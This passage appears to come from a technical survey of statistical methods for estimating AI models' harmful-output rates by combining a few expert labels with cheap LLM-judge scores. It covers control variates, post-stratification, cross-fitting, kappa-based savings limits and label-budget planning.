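Earlier multilevel methods estimate each term by plain averaging, with many samples for terms that take little compute and few for those that take more. Li and colleagues instead fit a separate kernel-based control functional to each term. The total is unbiased if every term uses the split-sample version. If f₀ is a judge and f₁ is an expert, their method is the two-layer estimator with β = 1.

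Their rule makes the number of samples at each level proportional to the cost of each sample there raised to the power −d/(2τ + 2d), where d is the number of variables and τ measures the smoothness of the density and the kernel. With no smoothness, the exponent is −1/2, the same square root as before. With two variables and τ = 2, it is −1/4. A thousandfold difference in cost then means taking about 6 times as many cheap samples as expensive ones, instead of 32 times as many, other things being equal, because the control functional already makes good use of each expensive sample.

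Given equal budgets, the method beat plain multilevel averaging and ordinary control functionals on a two-variable test function, a differential equation and an eight-parameter model of hare and lynx populations. These problems suit the method much better than text does because, like ordinary control functionals, it needs smoothness and few variables. In the two differential-equation problems, the levels were also solutions of the same equation with finer and finer steps, so the differences between them shrank. Nothing guarantees that a judge's verdicts and an expert's will converge in this way.

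### Estimating a mean by repeated sampling

An evaluator can also estimate a control's mean separately for each prompt, by having models generate the signal many times and averaging the results. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to measure accuracy on science and mathematics questions. Other models wrote two candidate solutions to each question, and the model under test chose the better one. Gemini 3 Flash then used the question, the solutions and the choice to predict whether the tested model's own answer would be correct. The control was that prediction minus the average prediction over ten repeats of the same procedure.

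If the predictions are well calibrated, ten repeats keep about nine-tenths of the possible variance reduction. Dong and colleagues estimated the accuracy of ten models from one subset of each benchmark and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full benchmark. The table gives the average gap, calculated from their published estimates. In one version GPT-5 mini wrote both candidate solutions, and in the other DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one.

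| Benchmark | Questions used | Plain average (points) | GPT-5 mini only | GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50 of 198 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 100 of 1,319 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

On AIME, the corrected estimate was worse for two of the ten models in each version. On GPQA, Dong and colleagues also compared using 12 separate answers to each question with using one answer and 11 comparisons. The corrected estimate was closer to the full-benchmark accuracy for four of five models.

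These gains are hard to explain from the theory. The control has mean zero for each question, so it cannot correct for an unusually hard subset. It can correct for lucky answers only if the comparison is related to the answer the model gave. Dong and colleagues argue that it is, because the tested model produces both. But if the model answers and compares in separate calls, the two are independent once the question is fixed, and the control should remove no variance. The ten models also answered the same questions, so their results are not ten independent tests. However, five models showed similar improvements on a different subset of 15 AIME problems.

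For harmful output, the equivalent would be to generate ten more replies to each labelled prompt and have the judge score them all. The labelled reply's score minus the average of the other ten is a valid control, and it is related to the expert's label because both assess the same reply. It corrects for unusual replies but not for unusual prompts. An evaluator who can draw new prompts would usually do better to use the same 5,000 judge scores on replies to those, since a fresh pool helps correct for both. Repeated sampling makes more sense when the list of prompts is fixed and the only uncertainty is how the model will reply.

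## What changes when the coefficient is estimated from the same samples?

Evaluators rarely know the best coefficient β\* in advance, because it depends on how often experts agree with the judge. They usually estimate it from the same labels they use to estimate the harmful-output rate. As with simplified control functionals, this reuse can bias the rate estimate, and errors in the coefficient also add variance. Both effects are small with 500 labels but can be large with 50.

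The calculations below treat the judge's mean p as known because, with a scored pool of 20,000, uncertainty in p contributes only about 1% of the variance.

### Why reusing the labels causes bias

Suppose the evaluator has only 50 labeled outputs, of which the judge flags 4.4 on average. The evaluator estimates β by dividing the sample covariance between labels and scores by Var(F), which is known almost exactly from the scored pool.

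If the sample contains eight flags, this coefficient averages 0.77 instead of 0.446, because F varies more in a sample with extra flags and the covariance grows with that variation. The evaluator then subtracts 5.6 points on average, when 3.2 would be right. If the sample contains one flag, the coefficient averages 0.11, and the evaluator adds 0.75 points when 3.0 would be right. Because the evaluator subtracts too much and adds too little, the estimate is too low on average.

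The exact bias takes a few lines of algebra. Let a = Y − θ and b = F − p for each output, so that both have mean zero. The sample covariance is the average of aᵢbᵢ minus the average of aᵢbⱼ over pairs of different outputs, and F̄ − p is the average of the b's. When these two are multiplied, independence makes the mean of every term zero unless one output supplies all three factors. There are n such terms, each with weight 1/n², so the product has mean E[ab²]/n. Dividing by Var(F) and changing the sign gives

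bias = −Cov(Y, (F − p)²) / (n Var(F))

In *No Free Lunch*, Mani and colleagues derived an equivalent formula. Chaganty and colleagues had already shown that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but had not derived its exact size.

For a binary judge, the formula simplifies to −(1 − 2p)β\*/n, which is −0.368/n in the running example. With 500 labels, the estimate is too low by 0.07 percentage points on average, less than a tenth of the 0.80-point standard error. With 50 labels, it is too low by 0.74 points on average, which is 15% of the true rate and 29% of the 2.5-point standard error obtained with the best coefficient.

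A judge that flags more than half of all outputs biases the estimate upwards instead. There is no bias if it flags exactly half. There is also none if Y and F follow a normal distribution, because the sample covariance is then independent of the sample means.

### A binary judge allows an unbiased estimate

The evaluator can avoid nearly all of this bias by dividing by the variance of F in the labelled sample instead of the pool. This is ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a regression line. For a binary judge, the fitted slope is Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀, where Ȳ₁ is the harm rate among the flagged labels and Ȳ₀ the rate among the passed ones. The overall rate Ȳ is F̄Ȳ₁ + (1 − F̄)Ȳ₀, so F̄ cancels out of the corrected estimate:

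Ȳ − (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀)(F̄ − p) = pȲ₁ + (1 − p)Ȳ₀

Survey statisticians call the right-hand side post-stratification. It weights each group's measured harm rate by the group's true size. In the earlier example with 29 harmful outputs, suppose 24 were among the 52 flagged and five were among the 448 passed. The harm rates are then 46.2% and 1.1%, and weighting them by 8.75% and 91.25% gives 5.06%, as before.

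This estimate is unbiased whenever both groups contain labels. The number of flags in the sample affects the precision of each group's estimated harm rate, but not its expected value. A sample with eight flags has an expected slope of 0.446, the same as any other sample, so it no longer inflates the coefficient.

Small samples sometimes contain no flags. In the running example, this happens 1.0% of the time with 50 labels and 16% of the time with 20. If the evaluator then uses the plain average of the labels instead, the overall bias is −0.04 points with 50 labels and −0.63 with 20.

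Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the same estimator from large-sample theory. They proved that, in large samples with a binary judge, no other well-behaved estimator using the same data has lower variance, and that optimally tuned PPI++ matches it. The two can still differ in small samples, as the bias calculation shows.

### Judges with more than two scores

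The result extends to any judge for which the average label rises in a straight line with the score:

E[Y | F] = θ + β\*(F − p)

Once the scores in the sample are fixed, least squares gives a slope that averages β\*, and Ȳ averages θ + β\*(F̄ − p). Subtracting the correction leaves θ. A binary judge always meets this condition, but a judge with three or more possible scores may not. Suppose, for example, that a judge gives three verdicts:

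| Verdict | Score | Share of outputs | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 85% | 1% |
| Unsure | 1 | 10% | 3% |
| Harmful | 2 | 5% | 77% |

The overall rate is still 5%, but the harm rate barely rises between the first two verdicts and then jumps at the third. Fitting a straight line removes 40% of the variance and leaves a bias of about −0.09/n, or −0.18 percentage points with 50 labels. Treating the verdicts as three separate groups removes 58% of the variance and is unbiased when every group contains labels, but with 50 labels the "harmful" group contains none in about 8% of samples.

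Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with three possible predictions and a continuous outcome. When the relationship between prediction and outcome was nonlinear, linear corrections still gave valid confidence intervals, but using a separate average for each predicted value gave narrower ones. Mozer also recommends grouping outputs by predicted value, and thinks users of prediction-powered inference have neglected this method.

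### The price in variance

An estimated coefficient is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, which adds variance even when there is no bias. Lavenberg and Welch worked out the cost for normal data in 1981. Verma and Hanawal (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Control Variates*, state the result for q controls with known means:

variance = (n − 2)/(n − q − 2) × (1 − R²) × Var(Y)/n

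With 50 labels, estimating one coefficient increases the variance by 2% (a factor of 48/47), and estimating ten increases it by 26% (48/38). If the first control has an R² of 0.335, adding nine more lowers the variance only if they raise R² above 0.46. If all ten together have an R² below 0.21, using the labels alone gives a lower variance.

For one control, the correction reduces variance only if

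|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

For normally distributed data, two-fold cross-fitting raises this threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), because each coefficient is estimated from half of the labels. The threshold rises from 0.14 to 0.21 with 50 labels, and from 0.24 to 0.35 with 20. *No Free Lunch* also gives a version for a finite scored pool, but it differs only slightly. With 50 labels and a separate pool of 1,000, the threshold is still 0.14.

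In their review of the field, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) conclude from this work that only highly accurate predictions help when labels are few. That is too pessimistic for normal data, where a correlation of only 0.24 can be enough.

When harm is rare, however, the normal formula greatly underestimates the variance added by estimating the coefficient. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.58, far above all these thresholds. Yet with 50 labels, estimating its coefficient by post-stratification raises the variance by about a fifth, not the 2% given by the formula. The judge flags only four or five of the 50 outputs, and uncertainty about the harm rate in that small group accounts for two-thirds of the remaining variance. The number of labelled outputs that the judge flags is therefore a better guide to the increase in variance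 than n.

### The exact variance of cross-fitting

Cross-fitting removes the bias for any judge, because each half of the labels receives a coefficient estimated from the other half. Mani and colleagues calculated its exact variance for any distribution of labels and scores with finite fourth moments, assuming a very large scored pool. Let C be the true covariance of Y and F, and Ĉ its estimate from n/2 labels. The variance is

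Var(Y)/n − C²/(n Var(F)) + E[(Ĉ − C)²]/(n Var(F)) + 2[Cov(Y, (F − p)²)]²/(n² Var(F)²)

The four terms are the variance with labels alone, the gain from a perfectly chosen coefficient, the loss from estimating the covariance, and the effect of using each half to correct the other. The final term is twice the square of the same-sample bias. With m labels in each half, the covariance error is

E[(Ĉ − C)²] = (E[a²b²] − C²)/m + (Var(Y)Var(F) + C²)/(m(m − 1))

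where a and b are the deviations defined earlier. For the running judge, the four terms have these sizes relative to the variance with labels alone:

| Term | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 100% | 100% |
| Gain from the judge | −33% | −33% |
| Error in the covariance | +31% | +3% |
| Dependence between halves | +11% | +1% |
| Total | 109% | 71% |

With 50 labels, a cross-fitted estimate is worse than one that ignores the judge. It breaks even at about 64 labels, whereas the normal formula would give ten.

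Mani and colleagues proved that cross-fitting with a judge whose scores are unrelated to harm multiplies the variance by n/(n − 2), an increase of 11% with 20 labels, 4% with 50 and 0.4% with 500. Adding a judge of unknown quality can therefore increase the variance even with power tuning, although the increase soon becomes trivial as the number of labels grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues had described tuned estimates in their simulations as "essentially never worse" than either labels alone or a coefficient of 1.

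Before collecting labels, evaluators can specify a plausible range for the judge's flag rate and for the harm rate in each group, then use the exact formula to calculate which method has the lowest variance across that range. In Mani and colleagues' illustration, the tuned estimator was best throughout the range with 50 labels, but no method was with 20. Fifty labels are not always enough for the tuned estimator to be best, as the judge in the running example shows.

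They also tested the theory on two datasets with yes-or-no labels, drawing 50,000 simulated samples for each setting. One used predictions from AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, and the other used classifications of galaxies. The AlphaFold predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels, yet cross-fitting beat using labels alone only with about 20 or more labels. Reusing the whole sample did so with about ten or more. On the galaxy data, cross-fitting needed 12 labels and reusing the whole sample needed six.

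Reusing the sample generally gave a lower mean squared error than cross-fitting in these tests, despite its bias. An evaluator who only wants a single accurate estimate may therefore reasonably accept the bias, but this reasoning does not extend to confidence intervals.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The usual confidence interval treats the estimated coefficient as if it had been fixed in advance. The reported variance is the sample variance of Y minus Ĉ²/Var(F), all divided by n, where Ĉ is estimated from the full labelled sample. The subtracted term is never negative, so the interval is never wider than the one from labels alone, even if the judge flags outputs at random.

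For normal data, if variances are measured as fractions of the variance with labels alone, the optimal coefficient would give a variance of 1 − ρ². Estimating the coefficient raises the true variance above this by (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1), while the reported variance falls below it by the same amount on average.

On the AlphaFold data with 20 labels, intervals from the reused sample contained the true value only 87% of the time. This was below the nominal level and worse than the coverage of both cross-fitted and labels-only intervals. The normal formulas predict coverage about this low. With 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the true variance is 43% of the labels-only variance, but the reported variance averages only 26% of it. The reported standard error is therefore about 23% too small, which would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to roughly 87%.

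Mani and colleagues repeated the test after adding noise to the predictions, which lowered the correlation to 0.48. Both methods then gave wider intervals. The cross-fitted intervals had the same coverage as intervals from labels alone, but those from the reused sample still had lower coverage.

Ordinary regression software already provides a better standard error. The software divides the squared residuals by n − 2 instead of n and accounts for how far the sample mean of F is from its known mean. For normal data, Verma and Hanawal prove that this variance estimate is unbiased, and they set the interval's width using Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

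Other studies have found fewer problems with small samples. Chen and colleagues simulated binary judges with about 20, 100 or 200 labels, and the intervals from both post-stratification and PPI++ had close to the intended 90% coverage. However, the true rates ran from 10% to 90%, and the judges flagged between about a quarter and three-quarters of outputs, so the flagged and unflagged groups usually both contained several labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that an estimated coefficient gave almost the same chance of detecting a real effect as the ideal one, even with 20 labels. Those data were normally distributed, and in that case estimating the coefficient from 20 labels adds only about 6% to the variance, according to the formula for normal data. Neither study is much evidence of how these methods perform with 20 labels and a harmful-output rate of 5%.

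### Comparing the remedies

The table compares the methods for the running judge. Typical error includes any bias, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Method | Bias, 50 labels | Typical error, 50 labels | Typical error, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 3.08 | 0.97 |
| Best coefficient, known in advance | 0 | 2.51 | 0.80 |
| Coefficient fixed at 0.3 | 0 | 2.58 | 0.82 |
| Same sample, Var(F) from the pool | −0.74 | 2.71 | 0.80 |
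| Post-stratification | −0.04 | 2.77 | 0.80 |
| Leave-one-out splitting | 0 | 2.89 | 0.81 |
| Two-fold cross-fitting | 0 | 3.21 | 0.82 |
| One split, without swapping | 0 | 4.30 | 1.15 |

Estimating the coefficient from one half of the labels and the harmful-output rate from the other wastes so many labels that, even with 500, the result is worse than ignoring the judge. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates recovers most of the loss. *The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) applies the same technique in engineering, taking it from Avramidis and Wilson (1993) to estimate how much a measurement would improve a decision.

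Leave-one-out splitting, which Oates and colleagues used for control functionals, estimates each coefficient from n − 1 labels instead of n/2, which roughly halves the extra variance. With a single judge, the additional computation is negligible.

**The jackknife.** This method also leaves out one label at a time, but it recalculates the whole estimate. If T is the estimate from all n labels and T₋ⱼ the estimate without label j, the jackknife averages nT − (n − 1)T₋ⱼ over all the labels. When Var(F) comes from the pool, the same-sample bias is exactly some constant k divided by n. The jackknife therefore averages

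n(θ + k/n) − (n − 1)(θ + k/(n − 1)) = θ

and the bias disappears completely. For least squares with a curved relationship, it removes only the largest part of the bias.

Verma and Hanawal compared the jackknife and leave-one-out splitting with the ordinary estimate in simulations where an algorithm repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards. The two resampling methods performed well when rewards followed a skewed gamma distribution, while the ordinary estimate was better for normal and log-normal rewards. Verma and Hanawal measured the quality of the algorithm's choices, so their results are only indirect evidence about estimating a mean.

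The evaluator can fix β at a value estimated in a previous evaluation, which keeps the new estimate unbiased. With 50 labels, any fixed value between about 0.16 and 0.73 has a lower typical error than post-stratification. With 500, the range narrows to 0.37–0.52. An earlier study with 200 labels would estimate this judge's coefficient with a standard error of about 0.12. That is precise enough for a new sample of 50, but for a new sample of 500, using the earlier coefficient is not clearly better than post-stratification.

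The coefficient also remains usable if the model changes. If retraining halves the true rate to 2.5% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the best coefficient falls to 0.29. An evaluator who keeps using 0.446 but measures the judge's flag rate again for the new model still gets an unbiased estimate, and reduces the variance by 15% instead of the 21% possible with the best coefficient.

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a method for choosing which items to label. The method estimates the coefficient from pilot data, then estimates it again after all the labels arrive. The second estimate makes sense with a large sample, but it reintroduces the dependence between the coefficient and the samples that fixing the coefficient from pilot data avoids.

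**Shrinkage.** Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, proposed moving an uncertain coefficient towards zero with ridge regression:

β̂ = Ĉ / (sample variance of F + α)

Ridge adds a positive number α, chosen by cross-validation on the labels, to the denominator of the coefficient so that a small variance there doesn't produce a huge coefficient. The experiments used more than 50,000 prompts and replies in which humans had marked whether a language model refused. Each setting was repeated 350 times with 1,000 unlabelled examples. For some models, the ordinary tuned estimate had up to 20% more error than labels alone, while ridge had about 10% less. For others, both methods cut the error by roughly 30%. Ridge helped most at around 20 labels and became almost identical to ordinary tuning as the sample grew.

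Eyre and Madras attribute the failures partly to judges whose scores vary little, and the variance of F was half as large in their example of failure as in their example of success. Their experiments are better evidence than their formula for the penalty, which includes a term for the judge's squared mean. That term should cancel because the same coefficient multiplies both averages of the judge's scores.

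A public implementation of PPI++ restricts the coefficient to between 0 and 1 and divides the sample covariance by n instead of n − 1. Both choices tend to make the coefficient smaller, so some users already apply mild shrinkage without knowing it. Shrinkage reduces the same-sample bias but does not eliminate it, because the coefficient still comes from the labels it corrects.

### Which method to use at which sample size

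With about 20 labels and a judge that flags few outputs, a coefficient from earlier data is the best choice. Without earlier data, ridge regression may give a more accurate estimate than labels alone, but the evaluator should not rely on a standard confidence interval around it.

With about 50 to 200 labels, a fixed coefficient is still a good option if a similar evaluation exists. Otherwise, post-stratification suits a binary judge once about ten flagged outputs have labels, which takes around 115 labels in the running example. The extra variance is then roughly 6–8%. If the judge gives several scores, the evaluator can merge the scores into two or three groups or use leave-one-out splitting.

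With 500 labels and one judge, the choice of method hardly matters, and post-stratification or ordinary regression is simplest. Cross-fitting is more useful when the evaluator fits many controls or a flexible curve, as in the split version of control functionals, because a complicated fit can match the random errors in the labels used to fit it much more closely than a single coefficient can. Five or ten folds are usually better than two, since each fit then uses 80% or 90% of the labels.

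## How much human labelling do judges save in practice?

With a large scored pool, a judge reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ². The judge in the running example would save about a third. Some papers instead report the multiplier 1/(1 − ρ²), so a saving of one-third is the same as having 1.5 times as many labels. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) reviewed earlier studies that used language-model judges this way and found that the multiplier was rarely above 1.5 and always below 2.

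### Predicting which reply people prefer

Chaganty and colleagues got their 2018 savings of 7–13% from simple metrics such as word overlap. Language-model judges did not do much better at first. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's reply to another's. They used 121 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena and 14 from MT Bench, a smaller set of comparisons, with at least 100 human verdicts per pair. The judges were GPT-4 and three reward models, which are trained to score replies as people would. The table gives the average saving in reference labels. In the last two columns, GPT-4's verdicts replace the human ones as the reference.

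| Judge | Arena, human labels | MT Bench, human labels | Arena, GPT-4 labels | MT Bench, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 10.6% | 5.7% | 22.8% | 14.6% |
| GRM, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% | – | – |
| Skywork (8 billion) | 8.3% | 7.5% | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| Skywork, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% | – | – |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | 12.2% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% | – | – |

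These figures are values of ρ², but Zhou and colleagues also ran the estimator 1,000 times at each sample size, and the observed reduction in error matched the prediction almost perfectly. The match was so close partly because they were estimating the average verdict in each pair's own dataset. The judge had scored that whole dataset, so the mean of the judge's scores was known exactly.

Fine-tuning the judge helped a lot on Chatbot Arena. For each chatbot, the judge was trained on human verdicts about the other chatbots, then tested on comparisons involving the one left out. An organisation that evaluates a new model every few months could likewise train its judge on old labels, without using any new ones.

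All these judges date from 2023 or 2024, and current models may do better. In preference tasks, though, the judge's ability may not be the main obstacle, since Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked human preferences no better than the cheaper Flash in Cowen-Breen and colleagues' tests. Training on human ratings may be more useful than a stronger judge. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) left the weights of the small model Qwen2.5-7B unchanged and learned a correction to its internal activations from individual people's ratings. This raised the average rank correlation with mean human scores from 0.449 to 0.579. Squaring these correlations suggests savings of very roughly 20% and 34%, though one person's rating is harder to predict than the mean of several.

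### Pairing real tests with simulated ones

Savings can be much larger when the cheap measurement closely reproduces the expensive one. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles and how far it strays from the centre of its lane, pairing real drives with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. Using the simulations as control variates reduced the variance of the estimates by 69.5–82.9%. In the best case, 138 real intersection events gave an estimate as precise as 807 would have given without control variates.

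The correlation in that case was 0.995, which would allow a 99% reduction with unlimited simulation. Luo and colleagues had only 781 additional simulated events, so the reduction is at most about 84% under the formula for a separate pool. When a judge is this good, collecting more judge scores is the obvious next step.

Simulation helped little with their other robot, which had four legs. They gave it 200 speed commands and measured how well it followed them, but the simulated errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real ones, and the variance fell by 0.3%. They then used 50 of the 200 real tests to train a predictor that also took the commanded speed into account. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 tests for the estimate, so the variance was only 6% below that of the plain average. Luo and colleagues write that matching this result without simulation would take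 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the tests used for training. The variances they report imply about 6% more.

In a third experiment, they trained such a predictor on other types of traffic scene, and it improved the correlation without using any tests from the target type. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning has the same advantage.

### Why harm may be easier to predict than preference

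Harm is often easier to judge than which of two good replies is better, which may come down to taste. Many replies to a dangerous request are plain refusals, and others are plain instructions. Disagreement between people still limits how much labelling any judge can save, as Chaganty and colleagues' formula showed. The largest share of labels a judge can save equals the correlation between two experts' independent labels of the same outputs. A judge that behaves like one more expert saves only the square of that correlation.

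The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* agreed with a kappa of 0.692. If they called about the same share of responses unsafe, their correlation was also about 0.69. A perfect judge could then save 69% of the labels needed from a single expert, and a judge equivalent to a third expert could save 48%. Lyu and colleagues cite initial agreement of only 0.413 among experts rating machine-written summaries, which would limit even a perfect judge to saving roughly 41%.

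*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports similar figures for safety ratings on a five-point scale. Three people and two judge models rated 80 items, some of them final responses and others the reasoning that preceded them. For final responses, the average correlation was 0.78 between two people and 0.82 between a judge and a person. The judges could therefore have saved about 67% of single-person ratings, out of a maximum of 78%. For the yes-or-no verdict of unsafe, the average kappa between a judge and a person was 0.74, which implies a saving of about 55%.

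These savings are several times larger than in the preference tests, but they come from a balanced sample. Harmful outputs are usually much rarer than in such a sample, so a judge's false flags reduce the savings more.

### What Cohen's kappa implies

Safety papers often report kappa and not ρ. For two yes-or-no labels,

κ = 2 Cov(Y,F) / (θ(1 − p) + p(1 − θ))

When the judge and the human flag equal shares of outputs (θ = p), the denominator of κ becomes 2θ(1 − θ), and κ = ρ. Otherwise κ is closer to zero than ρ, so κ² is a conservative estimate of the saving. For the judge in the running example, κ is 0.55 and κ² is 0.31, slightly below the true ρ² of 0.335.

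In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether translating or rewording a harmful request changes a model's response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses, and its kappa with a human annotator was 0.86 for unsafe compliance. If the judge and the annotator flagged equal shares of responses, kappa would equal their correlation ρ. ρ² would then be 0.74, and using the judge as a control variate would save nearly three-quarters of the human labels.

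An evaluator should not expect that saving on ordinary outputs, because the 185 responses, all labelled by one annotator, deliberately included extra unsafe ones. The paper does not give their share. They were presumably chosen using the judge's verdicts, since there were no human labels yet.

Suppose the judge had flagged half of the 185 sampled responses, and the annotator had agreed with 93% of the flags and 93% of the passes. Kappa would then be 0.86. In the full study, the judge flagged between 4% and 20% of responses as unsafe, depending on the model and wording. If it flags 10% and the agreement rates stay the same, the true harmful-output rate is 15.6% and ρ² falls to 0.51. If the judge had instead flagged 30% of the sample, and the annotator had also labelled 30% unsafe, ρ² would fall to 0.60.

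The same study compared Claude and GPT-4o as judges on 250 responses, balanced across models and wordings but without extra unsafe cases. One judge flagged 21 responses and the other 19. They agreed on 95.2% of responses, but kappa was only 0.67, which implies a ρ² of about 0.46. This estimate is rough because there were so few flags, but it is a more realistic guide for a harmful-output rate of about 8%.

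A high percentage agreement with human labels does not guarantee that a judge will save any labelling. Dorner and colleagues proved that at every level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%, a judge can report the correct overall rate and still have a ρ² of zero.

A high kappa does not justify skipping the human labels either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that compare two groups using uncorrected judge scores. When the groups did not differ, tests using scores from one biased judge with a kappa of 0.81 still found a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

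### When a judge can at most double the labels

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on the saving when the reference label and the judge's score are both yes-or-no. If the judge agrees with the reference at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a correct or safe reply, then ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge then helps no more than doubling the number of labels would, however large the scored pool.

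They had frontier models in mind. If an older model grades a multiple-choice test by comparing answers with its own, its grades match the answer key about as often as its own answers are correct. A newer model that knows more than its judge therefore meets the condition.

For harm, the condition is that the judge's overall error rate is at least as high as the harmful-output rate. The judge's errors are false flags plus missed harm, and the harmful outputs are correct flags plus missed harm. Missed harm appears in both sums, so the condition holds exactly when there are at least as many false flags as correct flags, which means the judge's precision is at most one half.

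The limit then follows from a short argument. For any judge that is positively correlated with harm,

ρ² ≤ precision × recall × specificity × (share of passed outputs that are harmless)

None of the last three factors can exceed one, so ρ² cannot exceed the precision. Dorner and colleagues derived the same limit with a longer argument, maximising ρ² over all error rates that satisfy their condition. They require at least 50% agreement to exclude judges that are usually wrong, because a judge that was always wrong would be as informative as one that was always right.

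The judge in the running example meets the condition. It errs on 5.75% of outputs, while 5% of outputs are harmful, and 46% of its flags are correct. Its actual multiplier is 1.5, well short of 2, because it misses a fifth of the harmful outputs. A judge's multiplier gets close to 2 only if the judge finds nearly all the harmful outputs, about half of its flags are correct, and harmful outputs are rare.

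This limit also applies to every other unbiased way of combining the labels with the judge's yes-or-no scores. Dorner and colleagues proved this with the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators.

They also measured multipliers for the leading models of 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the multiplier with yes-or-no scores stayed below 2 except when much stronger models judged the weak Llama 2 7B. On MT Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below 2. Using the probability that the judge assigned to an answer, instead of a yes or no, always raised the multiplier, but it was still below 2 when the evaluated model was better than the judge.

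### When the limit does not apply

The condition compares two error rates, so a judge can avoid it without being more capable than the evaluated model, as long as it recognises harm more reliably than that model avoids producing it. This is easiest when hostile prompts often succeed. The SARSteer judge, for example, mislabelled 46 of 500 samples, while people considered 186 of the 500 unsafe. Its ρ² of 0.68 corresponds to a multiplier of 3.1.

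Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit for such cases. If the judge's error rate is at least ε times the harmful-output rate, with ε no greater than one, the multiplier is at most 2/ε. The stricter judge from the earlier table, with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, errs on 1.95% of outputs when 5% are harmful, so ε is 0.39 and the limit is 5.1. The actual multiplier is 2.7.

A judge may also meet the condition overall but not within some category of prompts, where an evaluator can in principle save more than half of the labels. Such savings were rare in Dorner and colleagues' tests. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the multiplier was below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects. Even when Claude judged GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in only six.

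The theorem models each output only as a pair of labels. An evaluator who also uses next-token probabilities, or knows which prompts are riskier, could in principle do better.

### Planning the number of labels

An evaluator usually has to set the labelling budget before knowing the result. The standard method is power analysis, which calculates the sample size that gives a study a good chance, often 80%, of detecting a difference of a stated size. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the usual formulas to studies with a predictor. As a simple rule, the required number of labels falls by a fraction of about R², which equals ρ² for a single judge.

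For example, telling a model with a 4% harmful-output rate from one with 6%, as in the first section, takes about 1,860 labels per model for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.29 at the lower rate and 0.37 at the higher one, so with a large scored pool the requirement falls to about 1,230 labels per model. At five minutes per label, the judge reduces the expert time for both models from 310 hours to about 205.

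The rule assumes that the pool is much larger than the labelled sample. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out the requirement for a limited pool, which amounts to solving the earlier variance formula for n. If a study without a judge would need n\* labels, the number needed with the judge is

n = n\*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n\*/N)

The running judge reduces the number of labels needed from 500 to 335 with a pool of 20,000, and to 399 with a pool of 1,000. Kim also considers assigning more labels to the kinds of output on which the judge is less reliable. This reduced the total number of labels by up to 12.9% when R² was 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for the other, but by only about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

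The power-analysis paper tested its formulas on three medical datasets, some of whose results appear below.

| Quantity | Predictor | ρ² | Pool | Labels alone | With predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares of two pancreatic cell types | Donor's identity | 0.14 | 500 | 785 | 740 |
| The same | Activity of one gene | 0.97 | 500 | 785 | 325 |
| Average blood pressure | Age, sex, race and body measurements | 0.26 | 2,000 | 187 | 142 |
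| Share of skin images showing melanoma | Image model | under 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The gene's activity almost determines the cell type, but using it saves 59% of the labels rather than 97% because the pool is small. In the paper's simulations with 50 labels, a pool 10 to 20 times the size of the labelled sample gave most of the benefit.

The melanoma example is the closest of these to a harm evaluation because melanoma is rare, appearing in only 1.8% of the images. The image model ranks a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 83% of the time, but using it saves less than 3% of the labels. Ranking quality is therefore a poor substitute for ρ² when planning a study of rare events.

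The formulas are generally least reliable below about 25 labels. With 20 labels and a very accurate yes-or-no predictor, they overestimated the chance of detecting a difference by about 10%. In Arawjo's simulations, a ρ² of 0.4 gave an average multiplier of 1.57, but it was as low as 1.36 in some settings. At a ρ² of 0.2, the gain could almost disappear. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per group and refuses to report corrected results below 15. Thirty labels are still too few for the running example, because they would include only one or two harmful outputs.

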